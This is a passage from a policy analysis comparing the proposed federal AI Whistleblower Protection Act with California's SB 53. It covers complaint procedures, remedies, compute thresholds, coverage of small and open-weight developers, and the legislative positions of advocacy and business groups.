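The worker's act must also be "lawful", so an employee who breaks into a colleague's files to get evidence could lose protection. The case is harder if an employee copies confidential documents she was allowed to read and gives them to a regulator. Her employer might say that she misused trade secrets, and the bill has no rule for settling that dispute.

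### One complaint, from filing to trial

Suppose the product engineer in the pathogen example writes to his senator about the test results and the executives' decision to release the model without further safeguards. The company finds out and fires him. California law might not protect him, but the federal bill would cover his letter because he told a member of Congress about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

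Before he can go to court, he must file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the complaint procedure from the airline whistleblower law of 2000 (49 U.S.C. § 42121(b)), which gives workers only 90 days to file. The bill sets no other deadline for this step, so he would probably have to file within 90 days of his dismissal.

The Labor Department notifies the company and anyone else the engineer has named, then investigates. The burdens of proof resemble SB 53's, so once the engineer shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company must meet the higher standard. If the investigators find reasonable cause to believe him, the Department issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement. Either side can object and ask for a hearing, but under the airline law an objection doesn't suspend the reinstatement.

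If the Secretary hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the engineer can sue in federal district court, unless he is shown to have caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can then demand a jury, so he can get a jury trial only if the Department misses the deadline. If it rules against him on day 170, the airline law lets him appeal to a federal court of appeals, where judges review the decision without a jury.

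The time limits for a lawsuit are unclear. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after they knew, or should have known, the important facts, with a limit of ten years in every case. Legal 500 describes this as a six-year timeframe. But a worker who knows on the day of dismissal why the company fired them has only three years if both limits apply, and six if they can use whichever is later. The second reading has some support, because the ten-year limit would never matter if six years were already an absolute bar. In practice, the first 90 days are the bigger risk, because an employee who hears about "six years" and waits longer than 90 days may lose their claim.

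The bill also leaves unclear which burdens of proof apply in court. It applies the airline law's burdens to complaints before the Labor Department, but its rules for district court actions cover only juries and time limits. A company could argue that a worker who sues must meet a stricter test of causation, since the bill bans retaliation "because of" a report. A judge might instead keep the same burdens, since the lawsuit grows out of the complaint. SB 53 avoids this uncertainty by setting out the burdens for lawsuits.

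### What the worker could win

The federal remedies are much clearer than California's. A worker who wins must get his job back with the seniority he would have had, and twice the back pay he is owed, plus interest. He also gets compensatory damages, including his lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. The Department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and spent two years out of work, double back pay would come to $1.2 million before interest. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. Equity can be worth more than salary at an AI company, and Kokotajlo risked his when he left OpenAI. A court could award damages for lost equity, but it might not double them. The remedies also fit contractors less well, because a freelancer whose project has finished may have no job to return to.

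The bill offers no reward for a successful report. According to Luskin, Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets broad standards for an industry, which it hasn't done for AI. Results under other laws suggest that rewards can make a large difference. She cites an analysis of Justice Department figures in which whistleblowers' tips led to nearly $53 billion in civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023, around 70% of the total. According to Legal 500, an AI worker who knows that a company has defrauded the government might still earn a share of the recovery under the False Claims Act. The Act wouldn't reward a worker for reporting a dangerous model that the company had sold honestly.

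The ban on retaliation covers the terms of "post-employment", so a company couldn't, for example, take away a former employee's equity because she made a protected report. The bill would also make any contract or policy waiving workers' rights under it unenforceable, along with any agreement forcing them into arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. As with SB 53, the ban on waivers would override a requirement to get the company's approval before making a protected report, but not a promise never to criticise the company in the press.

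But unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't forbid companies from adopting contracts that block protected reports. It also doesn't require them to tell staff about their rights. An employee might read a strict confidentiality clause, assume it binds her and stay silent.

### Compared with SB 53

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Frontier developers | Anyone in business who pays the worker |
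| Who may report a danger | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Dangers | Those resulting from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Failure to respond to any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
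| Breaches of law | The act's transparency rules; almost any law through section 1102.5 | Federal law, in connection with AI |
| Security lapses | Those that create a catastrophic danger or involve a breach of law | Any that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art system |
| Recipients outside the company | California's Attorney General and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
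| First step after retaliation | Lawsuit | Complaint to the Secretary of Labor |
| Remedies | Injunctions and attorney's fees; damages unclear | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and fees |
| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Unenforceable |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required of large frontier developers | Not required |

The federal bill is stronger on most of these points, especially for engineers and contractors. SB 53 has one big advantage because it imposes duties on AI companies. An employee who reports that her company ignored its own framework can cite a document and a date. Under the federal bill, she may have to persuade a court that a danger was specific enough and that the company didn't respond "appropriately", a term the bill doesn't define.

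Nothing in the federal bill displaces state law, so a California employee whose report met the conditions of both could use whichever gave her the better claim.

### The bill in Congress

Grassley introduced the bill with two fellow Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and three Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House companion, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). LegiPlex's bill tracker entry, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the House bill as H.R. 3460.

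The two lead senators wanted the bill partly for Congress's benefit. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators and independent researchers do. Grassley called whistleblowers one of the best ways for Congress to keep pace with the industry. This may help explain why the bill protects reports to any member of Congress.

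The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) the day it was introduced, according to the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, not HELP, so he couldn't schedule a hearing or a vote on his own bill. Twenty-two groups wrote to HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A July 2026 copy of PolicySoup's tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, showed the bill still in committee and listed no hearings or amendments.

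In late September 2026, Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting. The attempt probably failed, because Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Its article doesn't name an objector or give a reason.

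Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was presumably the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana that would require developers to be able to shut down advanced models. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to it in mid-September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The other might have been Grassley's bill, but the count of two blocked bills isn't enough to establish that.

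Paul's reasons don't automatically apply to the whistleblower bill. He thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Grassley's bill sets no requirements for how anyone designs or runs an AI system. A senator could still have objected to the lawsuits it would allow, or to passing it without a committee vote.

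A senator may also object to a bill while supporting its aim. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centres, and Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, blocked it the next day because he thought it too weak. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that he then sought unanimous consent for his own version, and a Republican blocked that too. If a senator blocked Grassley's bill, the objection would show little about how many others would vote for it, and nothing about the views of open-source or civil-liberties groups.

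The bill and its House companion will lapse if Congress doesn't pass the bill before 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Supporters could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. Lawmakers sometimes save a stalled bill by adding it to one that has to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were trying in November to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

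The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Republicans will lose the committee chairs in January, including Grassley's and the HELP Committee's, so a Democrat will decide whether a reintroduced bill gets a hearing. In the House, Lieu's party will hold the majority instead of Obernolte's. Bipartisan work on AI may be harder than it was in 2025. Obernolte hadn't agreed to changes that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was making to a separate and much larger AI bill, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

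The elections also make the bill's protection for witnesses more relevant. Democrats have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Employees who know about such incidents are obvious witnesses. If the bill were law, a company couldn't retaliate against them for testifying about a violation or a security lapse.

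A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee that the bill will pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. The bill would then need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", but later that month he signed a voluntary AI safety accord with AI executives.

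## Do the protections reach small and open-weight developers?

SB 53 covers very few small developers, while the federal bill would cover almost any developer that pays its workers. Neither text exempts developers that publish their models' weights.

### Compute and payroll

SB 53 bans retaliation by every developer above 10^26 operations but requires only large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Coverage begins when a developer starts training a model that it intends to train with that much compute, so a safety evaluator who objects in the second week of a six-month training run is already protected. The act has no procedure for losing frontier-developer status, so a company that trained one such model and then switched to small ones would apparently keep it.

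The federal bill has no such thresholds, so a founder with one part-time contractor would count as an employer. The main federal law against job discrimination, by comparison, exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees.

The bill would not require small employers to file or publish anything, and they might never notice it unless a worker complained. But losing a case could ruin a five-person startup, which may not have enough money to pay even one engineer double back pay.

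Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill makes coverage depend on whether a developer publishes its model's weights. In the copy of SB 53 archived by AGORA, to "deploy" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, which a developer does by publishing weights. The act mentions open source only once, where it requires the California Department of Technology to consider the views of "the open-source community" when reviewing the act's definitions. The US Senate's text of the federal bill mentions neither open source nor model weights.

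### How much is 10^26 operations?

Developers rarely publish their total training compute, but outsiders can often estimate it from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

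A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or one sixteenth of SB 53's threshold. With the same data, a developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the threshold.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule uses the number of active parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion for each token, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). The rule gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25, or 93% of the threshold.

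The estimate covers only the initial training run, but SB 53 also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs), which can use a lot of compute. Later training could push a model whose initial run took 9 × 10^25 operations over the law's threshold. This is very unlikely for Kimi K2, because its later training would have to use more than thirty times as much compute as its initial run.

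### Open-weight developers above the threshold

Most well-known open-weight models are far below 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes these estimates:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8% |
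| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a harder case. Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, and Bloomberg called it the world's largest open-weight model, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it used for Kimi K2, to pass 10^26 operations in the initial training run. K3 is therefore probably below the threshold, though heavy reinforcement learning could have brought it closer.

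Even if K3 were above it, SB 53 would do little for the people who built the model, because the Labor Code protects only those whose employment contracts fall under California law. The federal bill probably wouldn't protect an engineer in Beijing either, because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise.

OpenAI is the clearest example of an open-weight developer that SB 53 covers. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the law's threshold, though it labels the estimate speculative. OpenAI can still be a frontier developer if GPT-5 is below the threshold, because training a single model above it is enough, even if that model is never released.

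SB 53's transparency duties apply only to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its whistleblower chapter covers dangers from a frontier developer's work on any "foundation model", which has no minimum size. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, used about a twentieth of the threshold, but the law would still protect an OpenAI safety evaluator who told California's Attorney General that the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. An evaluator who found the same thing at a startup with an identical model would not have this protection.

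The enacted whistleblower chapter still uses the broader term, and a court would normally follow the enacted words. OpenAI might dispute this reading by citing the Privacy Committee's September 2025 analysis, which lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the bill's late amendments.

xAI fits LawAI's description of a developer that has crossed the compute threshold but not the revenue one. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations. In February 2026 Elon Musk confirmed that xAI would soon publish Grok 3, an older model, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The same page carried a headline about his plan to merge xAI with SpaceX. SB 53 adds in the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control, and SpaceX's revenue is far above $500 million, so xAI may well count as a large frontier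 developer too.

Google also publishes the weights of some models, such as Gemma 4, while keeping its stronger Gemini models closed. Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google could be a frontier developer without the public being able to confirm it.

### Whose compute counts in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. Small firms can seldom afford to train a large model from scratch, so many fine-tune one that someone else has published.

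Suppose a company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. A ten-person startup downloads it and fine-tunes it to answer medical questions, using 10^22 operations. The startup's own training used only a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, but the finished model took more than the threshold in total.

SB 53 counts compute from "the original training run" and from any later modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". According to Curl (2025) in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, this seems to include the base model's compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the compute threshold as cumulative. On this reading, the startup's medical model is a frontier model.

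But that may not make the startup a frontier developer, because the definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay published before the bill passed, concludes from this that companies have no duties under the act when they customise someone else's model. A commenter on the essay disagreed, asking why the original training run wouldn't count when the act expressly includes it.

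The essay is probably right about the ten-person startup, because it would be odd to say that the startup "has used" compute that another company paid for and ran. The Privacy Committee's analysis supports this reading, since it describes a frontier developer as someone with access to enough compute to meet the threshold. According to its findings, the act also aims not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier.

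The counterargument is that the words "has used, or intends to use" might be there only to cover unfinished training runs. Courts must also construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which could favour a worker at the startup who lost her job after reporting a danger.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning more clearly than SB 53, which has no separate threshold for it. SB 1047 set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The startup in the example would have been below that threshold, at 1/3,000 of it.

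For now the problem is mostly hypothetical. A startup that fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 would be well below the threshold even if all of Moonshot's compute counted. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one. That looks unlikely for the Qwen model in Epoch AI's table, whose training compute was less than 5% of the threshold. But Curl points out that developers don't always disclose their compute, so a firm that builds on a much larger open model in future may not be able to find out whether it is covered.

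If a court did adopt the cumulative reading, a small firm would have only the basic duties of a frontier developer. It would not face the act's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. Its safety staff would gain protection from retaliation.

Curl also worries about the narrow reading, because companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open models to offer products close to the frontier while avoiding the act. He suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb but might still cover the ten-person startup, whose entire business is AI development, unless "substantial" meant large in absolute terms.

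He also raises distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can nearly match the teacher's abilities with much less compute. SB 53 probably doesn't count the teacher's compute, because the student is a separate model and not a modification of the teacher. Digital Trends reports that White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3, and that Moonshot hasn't publicly responded. Even if the accusation is true, the compute used to train Fable probably wouldn't count towards K3's total.

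The essay also warns that the original developer could have to report on versions of its model made by strangers. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and with open weights, it may not know that other people's versions exist. The Legislature never added the clarifying sentence that the essay proposed. Still, the duty falls on a developer that is "deploying" the modified version, so it probably doesn't cover a company whose model someone else has altered and released. An employee who reported the company for not publishing a transparency report in that situation might nevertheless have reasonable cause to think it had broken the act.

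California may settle some of these questions. The California Department of Technology took public comments on the definitions until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deploying a model that the act will cover them. A firm building on an undisclosed amount of compute can't tell. The act only lets the department make recommendations to the Legislature, although Curl writes that it can update the definition.

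### Five developers compared

The table applies the two texts and California's general whistleblower law to five cases in California. The large company exceeds both of SB 53's thresholds. The federal column shows what would happen if Congress passed the bill as Grassley introduced it.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a small open model | Not covered | Covers employees and paid contractors | Covers employees who report suspected breaches of law |
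| Firm above 10^26 with low revenue | Bans retaliation against covered employees; no anonymous channel required | Covers employees and paid contractors | Same, including breaches of SB 53's basic duties |
| Large company with open and closed models | Bans retaliation and requires an anonymous channel; staff can report dangers from either kind of model | Covers employees and paid contractors | Same, including breaches of its safety framework |
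| Nonprofit with paid staff | Not covered unless it trains above 10^26 | Probably covers employees and paid contractors | Covers employees who report suspected breaches of law |
| Unpaid contributor | No protection | Probably no protection | No protection |

The two texts differ most in how they apply to the startup. Suppose its only safety engineer finds that the model it is about to publish could help someone make a pathogen. California law protects her if she reports a suspected breach of a law, but SB 53 gives the startup no safety duties to breach. The federal bill would protect her if she reported that the founders had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. California's legislators wrote in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

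Staff at the low-revenue firm have more protection, but *More on SB 53* argues that this could make it too hard to dismiss people. The essay calls the act a "layoff shield" on the grounds that an employee facing dismissal could claim to be a whistleblower and, with hardly any evidence, get a court order freezing the decision for months. This exaggerates how easy it would be to get the order, because the judge must find reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act, and a dismissal violates it only if it was retaliation for a protected report.

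The essay's point about appeals is stronger, because the company must obey the order while it appeals, and a firm with little revenue could run short of money before it wins. Low-revenue firms don't have to run an anonymous channel, so the essay's objection that the channel would create a paper trail for other lawsuits doesn't apply to them.

None of the three exempts the nonprofit. The federal bill probably covers it, but this is not certain because the bill applies only to employers engaged in commerce or in an activity affecting commerce. The bill defines commerce broadly enough to include most organisations that pay engineers and distribute software across the country. A nonprofit with a small model would be outside SB 53 for the same reason as the startup.

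### Unpaid contributors

Volunteers do a lot of the work on open-source projects, and none of these laws is designed for them. LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor the rest of California's Labor Code covers volunteers. A project can retaliate against a volunteer by removing her access to its code or banning her from its discussion forums.

The federal bill's definition of a covered individual "includes" employees and independent contractors, which leaves a little room to argue that others count too. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, and its ban on retaliation concerns the terms of that work. A person who receives nothing from a project would probably not be protected.

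Even a small payment could bring someone under the bill's protections, because the bill requires only "any compensation". A student who accepts a $500 fee to test a model for dangerous abilities might count as an independent contractor. It is less clear whether free computing time would count as compensation.

Some contributors to open projects are employed by other companies. Suppose a cloud provider employs an engineer to work on a model that an outside nonprofit publishes. She tells a federal agency that the nonprofit is ignoring a serious danger, and the cloud provider fires her to preserve its relationship with the nonprofit. The federal bill would protect her because the AI violation she reports doesn't have to be her employer's. SB 53's rule on dangers would not, because it covers only the activities of the frontier developer that employs her.

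### Could a worker report a decision to publish weights?

The federal bill could also affect open-weight developers if publishing a model counted as an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Congress hasn't passed the bill, so no court has interpreted these terms, and any claim about whether publishing would count is a guess.

The definition of a security vulnerability requires a "failure or lapse in security", and a company that deliberately publishes a model hasn't suffered one. The words "theft or other means" in the definition could include an ordinary download if read alone, but "other means" more naturally refers to things like theft, such as an accidental leak or a bribe.

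An accident during a release would be a lapse, for example if an employee uploaded the weights of an unreleased flagship model instead of the small one the company meant to publish, or published a file containing passwords to the company's servers. Poor defences against distillation are harder to classify, because it isn't clear that someone who imitates a model has "acquired" it.

The model must also be comparable to the state of the art. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A court could rule either way on whether a model four months behind is "comparable", but would probably exclude most small open models.

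The first kind of AI violation is a breach of federal law. Policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Publishing weights is therefore not a violation in itself, although a particular release could still break a federal law. If Congress later banned or restricted open weights, workers could report releases that broke the new rules, and the whistleblower bill would not need to be amended.

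The second kind, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", is the most likely to apply. If internal tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a particular pathogen, and the company published the model anyway with no further safeguards, an engineer would have a strong case that the company had failed to respond appropriately. An engineer's general belief that open models are dangerous would not meet this test.

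Open-weight developers have some reason to worry about the word "appropriately". Since they can't recall a model after publishing it, a court might conclude that the only appropriate response to some dangers is not to publish. Developers could answer that publication also makes it easier for outsiders to find and fix problems, and that a danger isn't substantial if people can already get the same harmful help elsewhere.

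The bill protects reasonable mistakes, so an engineer who reported a planned release could keep her protection even if a court later decided the release was neither a vulnerability nor a violation. Her belief would be easier to defend with test results than with only the words "other means".

SB 53 is clearer about deliberate release. It requires large frontier developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", which implies that they may release others. The weight-related incident on its list involves "unauthorized" access, modification or theft, so an authorised download wouldn't count. A covered employee could still report a planned release as a catastrophic danger. The company couldn't defend itself by showing that the same information is already available from another AI model, because the act's exception for publicly available information covers only information from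 a source "other than a foundation model".

Neither text would make the release illegal. If the engineer told a federal agency about the pathogen tests, the company couldn't fire her for the report, but the agency would need some other legal power to stop the release.

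## Who supported, opposed or ignored the provisions?

AI safety groups, whistleblower organisations and several digital-rights groups supported SB 53, the federal bill or both. Business associations were the only recorded opponents of SB 53, and some objected specifically to its whistleblower rules. The best-known open-source and civil-liberties organisations have no recorded position.

Most of the evidence comes from California, where legislative committees publish the names of organisations that have registered a position on a bill. A position covers the whole bill, so a name on the list doesn't show what the organisation thought of any one provision.

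### When SB 53 was mostly a whistleblower bill

The April 2025 version of the bill is the best evidence of attitudes to the whistleblower rules, because it contained only those rules and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to it. Sixteen organisations, including its three sponsors, supported it. Many were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Policy. Oakland Privacy was the clearest civil-liberties group among the supporters, who also included an anti-pornography group from Colorado.

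The sponsors and their allies told the committee that safety hazards in older industries usually violate some existing law, so workers who report them are already protected. They said SB 53 would give essentially the same protection to workers in the AI industry, where very few such laws existed.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved this version by 13 to 0 and the full Senate by 37 to 0 on 28 May, with three members absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists Republicans on the committees among those who voted for it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the Senate voted before Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the transparency duties. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was responsible for the whistleblower part, approved the bill by 12 to 0 on 1 July,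 a week before those amendments.

But the lack of opposition in April didn't mean that business groups approved of the whistleblower rules. By mid-July, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and several technology associations had objected to them in writing. One complaint was that the rules covered contractors, which the spring version had already done in a rougher form.

### How the lists grew

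The table shows the number of organisations listed in the three committee analyses. Encode, one of the sponsors, appears under three names in the later lists but is counted once.

| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents of the bill | Whistleblower rules and CalCompute | The same, plus transparency duties and incident reports | The same, but narrower |
| Support | 16 | 38 | 54 |
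| Oppose | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The new supporters included trade unions, children's advocates such as Common Sense Media, and the Signals Network, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers. By September two more privacy organisations, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center, had joined Oakland Privacy. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the list.

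Some of these organisations may have cared little about whistleblowers. The University of California, for example, supported the bill, but it was also the Legislature's preferred host for the CalCompute computing cluster. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, told legislators that the cluster had received "nearly universal support".

Anthropic listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the things the bill would provide in its letter, which the Privacy Committee's September analysis reproduces. In August, 34 people signed a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that praised the bill for protecting employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act (Encode, 2025). They signed for organisations including Redwood Research, Common Sense Media, the Signals Network and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had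 refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, signed for the AI Futures Project.

Oakland Privacy didn't sign the August letter, but its registration in April is fairly good evidence that it supported the whistleblower rules, because they made up about half of the bill at the time.

The committee's list omits the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose representative spoke in support at the September hearing. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before.

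### Objections to the whistleblower rules

CalChamber and its allies registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if the Legislature made certain changes. Their July letter, quoted in the Privacy Committee's analysis that month, had a short section on whistleblowers. They wanted more protection against "abuse", which they thought could harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They worried that the people involved in managing risk could include anyone who tested a model or worked on trust and safety, which is a lot of people at a big company. They said they were exploring ways to reduce the danger of abuse but didn't propose any.

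The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a safety report may describe how an unreleased model works. But the bill protected reports only to government authorities and to certain people inside the company. Amendments the Privacy Committee proposed in the same analysis also exempted employees' reports from public-records requests, so a competitor couldn't get a report by requesting it, although an agency could still leak one.

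The coalition also objected to the July draft's definition of "employee", which included contractors. It feared this might later encourage claims that a company had misclassified its contractors and that they were entitled to other employment rights.

In September CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) went further and argued that the bill "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for a single industry. They said that existing law already covered AI safety, and that legislators had deliberately tied it to illegal acts so that everyone would know which reports were protected. They called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk.

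This was a direct attack on the main purpose of the provisions, which was to close the gap for dangers that break no law.

Neither of the two existing protections the associations cited fills the gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects workers who report unsafe working conditions, but the danger from an AI model mostly falls on people outside the workplace. The associations also wrote that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That seems to be a mistake, because the act's whistleblower section covers fraud and breaches of securities rules.

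Their point about vagueness is stronger, because two competent researchers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model was dangerous. But federal civil servants have worked under nearly the same wording for decades, and an employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief. The phrase also made the California bill narrower, since the July draft had protected any report that a developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The provisions do single out one industry, but Congress did the same for nuclear energy and airlines.

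The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill outright, mentioned whistleblowers only in passing, complaining that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". In the same letter, it criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the July draft no longer contained, so it may have reused some of its arguments against the spring version.

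### Objections to the rest of the bill

The business groups wrote far more about the transparency duties. In July the CalChamber coalition compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. In September CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

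They also said the bill should focus on dangerous models instead of large developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. If Wiener had accepted this argument, the law might have covered more small and open-weight developers, and open-source advocates would have had good reason to fight that change.

Other business arguments were closer to the open-source position because they raised problems that are worst for companies that publish model weights. The July letter said developers couldn't feasibly report incidents involving systems they didn't control. The September letter asked Wiener to clarify that a developer's duties didn't extend to versions of its model that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified.

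The open-source concerns that reached the Legislature came from business associations and were about incident reports and modified models. Neither letter claimed that protecting whistleblowers would make it harder to publish a model.

Legislators had already tried to accommodate open-weight developers. One of the July amendments would have required companies to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but only for models still under their control, whereas SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut them down.

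### Who narrowed the protections?

The final amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and left only employees responsible for certain risks with the right to report a danger. It is only partly clear who asked for these changes.

In late August, Wiener said he was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The Privacy Committee later listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

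But the CalChamber coalition hadn't asked for contractors to lose their protection, at least in its July letter. It had suggested a separate category, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. This would have dealt with the misclassification problem while protecting a freelance tester. Either someone asked for more in private, or the negotiators decided it was simpler to drop contractors.

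The origin of the narrower rule for employees is harder to trace. The July letter said that limiting protection to corporate officers and people involved in critical risk "helps to mitigate abuse". The July draft applied such a limit only to contractors, but the enacted law applies one to employees. This suggests the associations' argument had some influence, but the committee's list of changes doesn't mention the new limit separately or explain who wanted it.

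Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, told the September hearing that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders, to address "good faith concerns about large developers". He didn't blame any company or say who wanted contractors removed. As a sponsor asking legislators to vote for the amended bill, he had little reason to complain about it in public.

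Despite the concessions, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA all remained opposed unless amended. In their September letter, they questioned whether AI needed its own whistleblower rules and dropped their earlier complaints about contractors and abuse.

### Where were the large AI companies?

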